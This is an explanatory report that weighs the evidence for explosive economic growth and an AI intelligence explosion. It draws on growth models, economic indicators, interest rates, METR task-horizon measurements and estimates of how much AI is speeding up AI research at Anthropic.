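People who expect explosive growth reply that full automation would leave no weak links, because no task would have to wait for a person if AI could do all cognitive work and robots could do all physical work. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth does explode once machines take over the last human tasks. The two sides disagree about how soon that will happen and whether something other than labour would then limit growth.

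Land is one input that could limit growth, because reinvestment cannot produce more of it. The condition for hyperbolic growth requires only that γ exceed 0.68, so land and other fixed inputs could account for almost a third of production without preventing an explosion. But this assumes that their share stays constant. If the elasticity of substitution between land and everything else is below 1, land's share will rise as other inputs become plentiful, and growth will eventually slow, though possibly only after a very large increase in output.

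Customers may also prefer people for some services. Erdil and Besiroglu suspect that those who raise this objection underestimate AI that can replace people across a wide range of work. That is a good answer where customers care about the quality of the result, but better machines can't automate a task when the customer is paying for a person to do it, as when a concert audience wants to hear a human pianist. How much such services would limit growth depends on how much of them people want as they get richer.

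Governments could create weak links by law, for instance by requiring human supervision in hospitals and courtrooms. Erdil and Besiroglu think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth because the gains from evading it would be so large. They cite Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machinery. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Britain had repealed them by the 1840s. The comparison is weaker than it looks because a government can require human doctors in its own hospitals much more easily than Britain could stop foreigners from copying machines.

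### Acemoglu's estimate

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He used Hulten's theorem, which states that, for small changes, a cost saving in one task raises the whole economy's productivity by the saving multiplied by the task's share of the economy. Acemoglu assumed that about 20% of American work tasks are exposed to AI and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments with early AI tools suggested savings of 27% on labour costs, or 14.4% of a task's total cost. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.66% over the decade, less than 0.1 percentage points a year.

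The theorem holds for small changes, so most of the dispute is over the inputs. Jones and Tonetti report that Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times his estimate. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the gap between low and high estimates largely to whether researchers assume AGI, and note that the low estimates cover only GPT-4-generation models. Acemoglu's method also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries.

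By 2026, Acemoglu's inputs look too low. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the same theorem as a first approximation. They estimate that workers already make significant use of AI on 14% of tasks, and that in mid-2026 they used it about one in ten times they performed those tasks. They assume savings of roughly 26% to 36% each time. Multiplying these figures by labour's 60% share of income implies that AI had already raised productivity by 0.2% to 0.3%, between a third and a half of what Acemoglu expected over ten years. This gain is calculated from assumed savings, not observed in the national accounts. Even in their modest scenario, it reaches 0.7% by the start of 2030.

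In July 2026, Acemoglu and more than 200 other economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging governments to study and prepare for an AI-driven economic transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). A transformation on that scale would need far larger gains than he had calculated. However, his estimate covered only ten years and a particular set of AI abilities, and he did not withdraw that estimate in the letter.

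### The $44 trillion scenario

The paper by Korinek, Jones and colleagues is also the source of the scenario that Clark presented in Bangkok, in which American output reaches about $44 trillion by 2030. The Anthropic Institute working paper, published in September 2026, contains three scenarios that differ in how much AI can do, how widely people use it and how often it works alone.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
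|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity in those tasks, compared with no AI | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| American output | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| Output compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

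The figures are in 2025 prices, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which accompanies the paper, so inflation contributes nothing to the increase. Clark compared the $44 trillion with a current level of just over $30 trillion, which Asianet Newsable (2026) gives as $30.77 trillion. Spread over four years, that increase is between 9% and 10% a year. In the paper, the increase is 40% over the three and a half years from mid-2026 to the start of 2030, or about 10% a year. Growth is much slower than this at first and much faster by the end, but the final year's 15.4% is still only about half the threshold for explosive growth.

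In the extreme scenario, AI handles more than six times the share of tasks that Acemoglu assumed and saves much more on each, so productivity ends up 13.4% higher than it would have been without AI. Output rises by 32%, much more than productivity, because firms respond by investing heavily, which makes the capital stock 56% larger. The gain in output could fall to 21% if investors were less willing to supply that capital, and would be 43% if they supplied any amount at an unchanged return.

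The most doubtful assumption is that workers will go from using AI 10% of the time on tasks where it helps to using it 60% of the time by 2030. Korinek and colleagues note that people have taken up language models unusually quickly, but that new technologies have historically spread much more slowly than the assumption requires. They assign no probabilities to the three scenarios and say none can yet be ruled out. Anthropic reports that some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

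Clark, quoted in Report, said that growth on this scale would imply new industries and inventions, but the model contains very little of either. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, because physical tasks still hold research back and discoveries take time to yield benefits. Nearly all the growth comes from doing existing office work more cheaply and from the investment that follows. Korinek and colleagues also leave out advances in robotics and say that their model cannot generate a singularity. Some reviewers thought the model underestimated how much AI could speed up technological progress, so the $44 trillion figure is not an upper limit, but it is not evidence that a singularity has begun.

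In Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), Korinek says the next year or two will show how quickly AI's abilities, use and resulting productivity gains are growing. Early data may not show which of the three scenarios is unfolding, because the scenarios diverge mainly after 2027 and other economic shocks could hide the differences between them.

### Which models give a date

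Jones and Tonetti's model is the only one in this section that produces its own date for a mathematical singularity. They ran it with two sets of assumptions. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American private business since 1950, growth rises slowly, reaching only 2.5% a year by 2075. In the extreme case, where AI makes the whole economy automate as quickly as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060, which is still later than the 2040s.

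Both results are provisional. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quoted an earlier draft in which a growth explosion might become detectable only some time after 2100. The 29 March version still carries a warning that its numbers may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026), a blog post responding to a talk by Jones, reports that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mostly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones does, a disagreement about engineering and adoption that the growth equations cannot settle.

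The dates in Acemoglu's estimate and the Anthropic scenarios are the ends of the periods they cover, not predictions of a singularity. GATE produces paths with dates, but these paths depend on the user's assumptions about computing power. Aghion, Jones and Jones give conditions for an explosion but no date, as does most of the work Trammell and Korinek reviewed.

Erdil and Besiroglu's equations also give only conditions for explosive growth, but the two researchers judge the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 to be about even. They report that a 2021 study by Davidson tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI is developed. Neither probability is specific to the 2040s.

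## Tests against economic data

Growth models imply that wages, investment and the capital share should change in particular ways as machines take over more work, and statistical offices measure all three. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus (2017) used American data to check whether these changes had begun. He circulated a first draft in 2015, and the journal version (Nordhaus, 2021) still concluded that an economic singularity is not near. He defines this as growth above 20% a year, which is below the 30% that defines explosive growth.

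### Two routes to faster growth

Nordhaus points out that fast progress in computing need not speed up economic growth. People still need food, and production still takes labour, energy and materials. Growth accelerates sharply only if information can replace other goods in what people buy or other inputs in what firms produce.

On the demand side, suppose that productivity grows by 10% a year in information services and not at all in handicrafts. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, consumers spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper, and overall growth rises towards 10%. If the elasticity is below 1, they spend a growing share on handicrafts, which is the Baumol effect, and growth falls towards zero. Even the first case does not lead to a singularity, because the economy can never grow faster than its fastest sector.

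Nordhaus tested whether spending shifts toward the categories whose prices fall fastest, using 89 categories of American consumption since 1929. Those categories slightly lost share of spending, which slowed growth in total consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Telecommunications, internet services and similar categories gained share as a group, but he found no consistent pattern within the group.

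The supply-side route has no such limit. Firms combine workers with "information capital", meaning computers and software, which improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, information capital gradually takes over production. Since the economy makes this capital itself, extra output pays for more of it, and growth keeps accelerating. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. After about 70 years, growth exceeded the range of his chart. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, notes that this happens even though the rate of innovation stays constant. In the simulation, workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but their wages still rise, by 200% a year in year 80.

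### Nordhaus's supply-side tests

The first six tests below come from the 2017 revision. The last two come from an earlier version, as summarised in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?*.

| Quantity | What a coming singularity predicts | Result | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | |
| Productivity growth | Accelerating | Negative, peaked in the 1950s | |
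| Capital share | Rising towards 100% | Positive, up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Until about 2100 |
| Capital relative to output | Rising ever faster | Negative, falling slowly since 1960 | |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rising towards 100% | Positive | More than 100 years |
| Hidden gains from information technology | Fast productivity growth in other industries | Negative | |
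| Price of capital goods | Falling fast | Negative, falling slowly outside computing | |
| Wage growth | Accelerating | Negative, slowing | |

The dates come from extending recent trends to the point where capital receives 80% of income or information makes up 80% of capital. In the simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital's share of income reaches about 80%.

The elasticity test is the most important, because the supply-side route depends on it, but it is also the least conclusive. Nordhaus's estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if technology favours neither capital nor labour, but 0.66 if he allows for a steady bias towards one of them. Both estimates are based on past machines. AI might do work that no earlier machine could, and the elasticity would then rise with no earlier sign of it in the data.

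The test of capital relative to output is also limited, because a falling ratio is evidence against the early stages of Nordhaus's model but not against every kind of growth explosion. In his equations, output per machine grows without limit near the singularity. Even when he adjusts machines for quality, the ratio of capital to output eventually levels off.

### The Stanford tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* is the most direct update of Nordhaus's tests and follows twelve indicators monthly. It keeps his tests of productivity, the capital share and information capital, and adds output growth, interest rates, energy use and the role of capital along supply chains. The 1 July 2026 edition reports "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

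| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence | Capital share; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; computing equipment's share of equipment; software's share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Output growth; total factor productivity; labour productivity; primary energy use; two measures of capital's role in supply chains |
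| Contradictory | None |

An indicator is rated mild if it reaches the 80th percentile of the range the lab would expect by chance, and strong if it reaches the 95th. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, two or three of the twelve would be rated at least mild by chance. Six were, but many of these series move together, so they are not independent.

The lab also measures changes from 2010 levels and deliberately counts the continuation of an old trend as evidence. Both strong ratings reflect such trends. The capital share was rising long before language models existed, and economists disagree about how much of the rise comes from housing or measurement error. The direct measures of growth and productivity are all rated neutral.

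According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, workers received 53.8% of income in the non-farm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. That leaves about 46% for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, the capital share would reach 80% in the late 2090s, so ten more years of data have hardly changed his projected date.

### Productivity and investment

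Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, claims that American productivity growth doubled in 2025, to about 2.7% from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Ma, 2026, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). But five months later, the lab's tracker still showed no break in labour productivity.

AI can explain only a small part of the increase Brynjolfsson describes, which is more than one percentage point in a single year. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the share of work hours involving generative AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to just 5.7% by mid-2025. Using assumed savings per task, Korinek and colleagues calculate that AI's total contribution to productivity by mid-2026 is 0.2% to 0.3%.

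Investment has changed much more than productivity. Combined capital investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025, and is forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.5% of American output, though the companies also build abroad. Yet the tracker shows that computing equipment's share of all business equipment has only returned to its level of the early 2000s. The spending is also poor evidence that AI is productive, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not the centre ever earns a profit.

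### Research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates how much growth each unit of research effort produces. It measures effort as research spending divided by the wages of skilled workers. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth has slowed, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Thorstad's figure for Moore's law, an eighteenfold rise in research effort since 1971, comes from the same paper. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity has fallen for crops and medicines.

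The result depends on measuring progress in percentages. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip adds billions today, while it added a few thousand in 1971. Percentages are still the right measure, because a singularity requires the percentage growth rate to rise.

These data make a slowdown look more likely than an explosion as long as people do the research. Research effort has to double every 13 years just to keep growth steady, and the number of researchers cannot keep doubling if population levels off. AI could change this, since the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has recently doubled about every nine months. Bloom and colleagues' data cannot show how much of that computing power could do a scientist's work, or whether other bottlenecks would limit its benefit.

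### Gordon's slowdown

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the fastest progress is over. His main evidence is total factor productivity, the part of output that more workers and more capital do not explain.

| Period | Growth in total factor productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1920 to 1970 | 1.89% |
| 1970 to 1994 | 0.57% |
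| 1994 to 2004 | 1.03% |
| 2004 to 2014 | 0.40% |

Gordon attributes the half-century of fast growth to inventions such as electricity, the combustion engine and running water, which transformed nearly every part of life and could do so only once. Computers mostly changed communication, entertainment and the handling of information, and their boost to growth faded after about ten years.

Nordhaus calculates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014, but economic growth slowed during the second half of that period. This is strong evidence against the idea that cheaper computing automatically speeds up the economy. Kurzweil expected growth to speed up, and wrote in his 2001 essay that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5% a year. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) finds that between 2002 and 2024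 growth exceeded this rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic.

Gordon's forecast has been too pessimistic so far. He expected American income per person to grow by about 0.8% a year until 2040, but it grew roughly twice as fast in the ten years after 2014. The slowdown also looks less decisive over a longer period. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, while growth in world output has accelerated over the past 10,000. A commenter in the forum discussion of Nordhaus's paper would add at least 20 to 40 years to a date like Roodman's 2047, because periods of acceleration and stagnation tend to persist. This correction is reasonable, but it still relies on the doubtful ancient data behind Roodman's curve.

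### What interest rates imply

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed a test that looks at expectations instead of past growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. In the standard model of saving,

r = ρ + γg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is expected growth in consumption and ρ is people's impatience. The last term, γ, measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 2% a year goes with an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% with a rate of 31%. Chow and colleagues also found that forecasts of faster growth have gone with higher long-term rates across countries.

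The fear that AI will kill everyone should also raise interest rates, because people have no reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Low rates are therefore evidence that people don't confidently expect either outcome.

In early 2026, inflation-protected US government bonds yielded a little under 2% over ten years and about 2.6% over thirty. Ten-year yields had been above 4% in early 2000. An earlier edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* rated real interest rates neutral, but the lab had raised the rating to mild by July. Rates near these levels rule out a widespread belief among investors that explosive growth is certain and close.

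They provide much less evidence about a singularity in the 2040s. The table shows the same equation applied to a thirty-year bond bought in 2026, assuming that growth stays at 2% until 2046 and then may jump to 30%.

| Probability of the jump | Yield on the bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 25% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance adds only a third of a percentage point, because the bond keeps its full value in the other 90% of cases. Government borrowing or demand for safe assets could easily hide a change that small. The test works better over short periods. If investors saw a 50% chance of the jump in five years, the ten-year yield would be 7.7%.

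Investors may also be wrong. Chow and colleagues argue that anyone who knew better could profit by betting on higher rates, which should make prices more accurate. But a trader who is right about 2046 may have to wait many years to profit, and few funds give their traders that long.

### Delayed gains

Brynjolfsson explains the missing productivity with a "J-curve". When a company adopts a major new technology, it spends heavily on training, reorganisation and new ways of working. Accountants record most of this spending as a cost instead of an investment, so productivity at first looks lower than it is. Later, as the company benefits from these changes, measured productivity rises quickly. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson estimated that counting such hidden investment in computing would have made American total factor productivity 15.9% higher in 2017. Spread over several decades,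 that is a few tenths of a percentage point a year, which is too little to offset the slowdown Gordon describes.

Data can refute the J-curve only if its supporters say how long the dip should last. Brynjolfsson says that the "harvest phase" began in 2025. If he is right, productivity growth should average well above 1.4% through about 2030. Even that could be a repeat of the internet boom, which lasted a decade and did not lead to explosive growth.

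The Foundation for American Innovation offers a stricter test, based on a simple statistical model fitted to quarterly growth since late 2020 and projected to the end of 2027. One quarter of growth at a 5% annual rate would be within the normal range, while one at 10% would be strong evidence of a break from the earlier pattern unless the economy was recovering from a crisis. Musk has forecast double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months of the start of 2026, or by the middle of 2027.

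### Free goods

Kurzweil argues that output statistics miss most of the value of digital products. The computer he used as a student cost $3.1 million in 1963, and a far more powerful phone now adds only a few hundred dollars to measured output. He values users' time at the minimum wage and estimates that Facebook was worth $287 billion to Americans in 2020, and all social media over $1 trillion.

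Kurzweil's figures are too small to support his argument. His estimate of a trillion dollars was about 5% of American output in 2020. Even if the statistics missed all of it and it had all arrived since 2005, counting it would add about 0.3 percentage points to annual growth. His method also overstates the value, because people without Facebook would still have enjoyed the hours they spent on it in another way.

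Nordhaus reached a similar conclusion from spending data. Businesses buy about three-quarters of information technology, so if statisticians underestimate how much it has improved, the gains should appear as fast productivity growth in the industries that use it. Between 1987 and 2014, only the computer and electronics industry itself stood out. Consumers' purchases of information technology make up about 2.5% of output, so underestimating productivity growth in that share by 10 percentage points a year would hide 0.25 points of total growth. Nordhaus gives 0.025 because of an arithmetic error, but the correct figure is still much smaller than the slowdown since 1970.

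Researchers can now also measure the value of free AI services by asking users how much money they would accept to give them up. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans got $97 billion of such value from generative AI in 2024, about 0.3% of output. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* shows the total growing between July 2025 and July 2026, although the value per user fell slightly after March. The free-goods reply could still prove right, but surveys would have to find benefits worth many percent of output, which they have not done so far. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that governments cannot tax benefits that nobody pays for, so a boom in free services would do little for public finances.

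### Late acceleration

One defence of Kurzweil's 2045 date is that hyperbolic growth can look ordinary for a long time. But if world economic growth rises smoothly from today's 3% a year to infinity in 2045, it must pass 6% by 2036. Growth below 6% in 2036 would therefore refute this defence.

The reply is harder to refute if the explosion starts in a new, fully automated part of the economy, as in Christiano's example. Suppose such a sector makes up 0.1% of output and doubles every year, while the rest of the economy grows by 2% a year. The sector adds a tenth of a percentage point to growth in its first year, too little to detect, but about 1.5 points in the fifth year and about 10 in the eighth. Growth could then look normal throughout the 2030s and explode in the early 2040s.

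Two of the Stanford indicators might give an earlier warning. They measure the share of customer spending on a product that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counting the product's whole supply chain. In an industry where machines built more machines without human labour, this share would reach 100%, even if the industry were still a tiny part of the economy. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly.

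## Measurements of AI doing AI research

AI research could speed up for years inside a few laboratories before the effect appeared in national statistics, so measuring the research itself is a more direct test for an intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement in AI to speed up later research by more than rising difficulty slows it down, so fast progress alone is not enough. Nobody measures this directly, and the figures people cite for it are mostly of things that are easier to measure, such as test scores or the amount of code that AI writes.

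### Task time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The test set has more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and skilled professionals are first timed on most of them. METR then runs each model six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human working time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the task takes a person, and the AI usually finishes several times faster.

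Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of about an hour. In spring 2026, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

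METR warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Its original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, as it notes in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). Once a model succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate falls to half. METR would have to extend the curve beyond the tasks it has, and a few lucky or unlucky runs could change the estimate a great deal. Other tests have the same problem. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, finds that tests meant to stay hard for years become saturated in months.

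A feedback loop should make doubling times shrink. For models released up to March 2025, METR found an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbola, so there was no sign of a feedback loop. The 89-day figure suggests doubling times have since shortened, but AI research tools may not be the reason. Companies also began training models to reason at length in 2024 and were spending far more on computing.

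The tasks are also cleaner than most work, since they are self-contained and a program can usually score them. METR compares AI agents with a new hire who doesn't know the project. The agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the level of ability differed greatly between them. The narrow range of tasks matters less for an intelligence explosion than for the economy, because much of AI research is programming. But researchers must also decide which ideas are worth trying, which the tasks hardly test.

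### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published the most about its own use of AI. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company published in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

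An eightfold increase in code overstates the increase in progress. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck because people now struggle to review all the code. Comparing AI and human research decisions is more informative. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Anthropic test in which Mythos Preview's choices beat those of human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

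Models have had mixed results on tests of AI research, according to the same paper. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation for recent models, the models generally do better on optimisation problems than people given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. The test problems also differ from those that come up in training a real model, and none of these figures measures how fast a laboratory's research is moving overall.

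METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to examine the speed of AI progress directly. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw scores for unreleased models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, mainly uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. It compares the score's growth since October 2025 with its growth over the preceding period.

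| Estimate | Speed compared with before | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same, under other choices of method | | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | About 2 times | 1.3 to 3 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's main estimate, that Anthropic is improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figure for all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

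In informal polls, some Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to twelve times faster. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. The gap between these estimates and the overall pace of model development could reflect exaggeration, bottlenecks between one person's work and a finished model, or both. Researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions play a smaller part.

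There are several reasons to doubt the doubling. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Kelvin Chan and Kaitlyn Huamani, reports METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program can grade. The period before the acceleration may also have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress look fast. Outsiders cannot check much of the argument because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving other developers a roadmap. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

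Successive estimates of the speed-up seem to show it rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists at least 1.5 from the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, about 1.7 for Haiku 5.5 and 1.9 from METR, all within roughly six weeks. But METR's figure is higher than Haiku's because it includes newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz concedes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace of progress. The internal models make that reading harder to defend, though they cover only a few months.

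### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is plausibly the cause. The company wrote in its IPO prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold (quoted in Ajeya Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

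She may be right, but METR's numbers are not enough to confirm it. The central estimate is just under two, and the range extends well below that. The threshold also requires a comparison with the fastest earlier period, and the period used may have been slow. In a separate review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, METR found it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

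Cotra also observes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year. The whole theory depends on whether it compounds, and a single measured doubling is not enough evidence to tell.

### Experiments outside the laboratories

METR's 2025 trial is a good reason to distrust workers' estimates of their own speed. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. It increased their time by 19%, yet afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

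The tools have improved since then. In METR's February 2026 follow-up, developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although both margins of error included zero. The true savings are probably larger, because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. The first trial's finding that AI slows developers down is therefore out of date, but its participants also misjudged how AI affected their speed, which still matters for any survey of laboratory staff.

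*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites two studies of how well AI does research without people. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research, too few to estimate a failure rate, and found weaknesses in both taste (choosing what to try) and execution. In *Can LLMs generate novel research ideas?*, Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI's research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, so it isn't clear that AI is weaker at ideas than at execution.

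### How strong the loop is

Tom Cunningham of METR and eight other economists tried to turn such evidence into a test of whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, they reduce the condition to a product of three terms:

(growth of software efficiency ÷ growth of research effort) × 6.5 × u > 1

The 6.5 is the number of ECI points a model gains when software efficiency rises 2.7-fold, and u is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about 1. The condition then holds if u is above 0.15, that is, if one more point makes research over 15% more productive.

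This is because models gain about seven points when software efficiency triples. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points nearly triple it, which is what the next tripling of efficiency requires. If each point adds less, research effort falls behind and progress slows unless more people or computing power make up the difference.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Models had risen 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, which puts the whole product at 0.56. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop is probably weaker than this estimate implies.

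An average over 16 points could, however, hide a recent rise. If the entire gain came in the last eight points, it would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the value to be increasing, and mention OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in the six months to mid-2026. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

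The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Much of the difference between his result and that of Cunningham's group could come from their estimates of how much AI helps. Technical workers surveyed by METR said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. With that range, Cunningham's formula implies that the loop would need to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times stronger, which overlaps with Naam's range.

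Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a second model for relating the new evidence to his claim. It describes the loop with a reproduction number, like that of a contagious disease. If the number is 0.5, an improvement of 10 units leads to 5 more in the next cycle, then 2.5, and so on, for a total of 20. The loop then doubles the pace of progress but does not make it accelerate indefinitely. If the number is above 1, each cycle adds more than the last.

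Naam's estimate corresponds to a number between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI should speed progress up by 11% to 25%. On METR's central figures, AI sped Anthropic up by about 60%, which corresponds to a number near 0.4, higher than Naam's estimate but still well below 1. This calculation assumes that the loop has had time to settle. If the number had only recently passed 1, progress would also look modestly faster at first, and an observer in late 2026 could not easily tell whether the number was above or below 1.

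A loop can also start strongly and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that needs two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If both initially use the same amount of computing, making one infinitely efficient only halves the total computing used. They call such episodes growth spurts. AI is likely to produce them wherever results are easy to check, and a spurt would probably look the same as a lasting acceleration on Anthropic's benchmark index.

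### The computer scientists' objections

Yann LeCun has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence, because text alone does not teach a machine how the physical world works. He also argues that errors accumulate, because a language model produces its answer one piece at a time. If each piece has a 1% chance of going irretrievably wrong, an answer of 100 pieces has only a 37% chance of being sound, and an answer of 1,000 pieces has almost no chance.

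The arithmetic is right, but the growth in models' time horizons has since contradicted the conclusion. Models now finish tasks that require thousands of steps because they can test their work and correct mistakes, so they can often recover from an early error. In 2022, LeCun also said that no model trained on text would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were soon answering questions about this correctly. His broader point about learning from the physical world has held up better, and robotics remains far behind software. But that lag isn't much of an obstacle to automating AI research, which takes place on computers.

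Gary Marcus claimed in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Benchmark results since then suggest otherwise, but his complaint that the systems are unreliable has held up better. A model's 50% horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model fails half the time. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes when METR first tested it, but its horizon at 80% reliability was only about 25 minutes.

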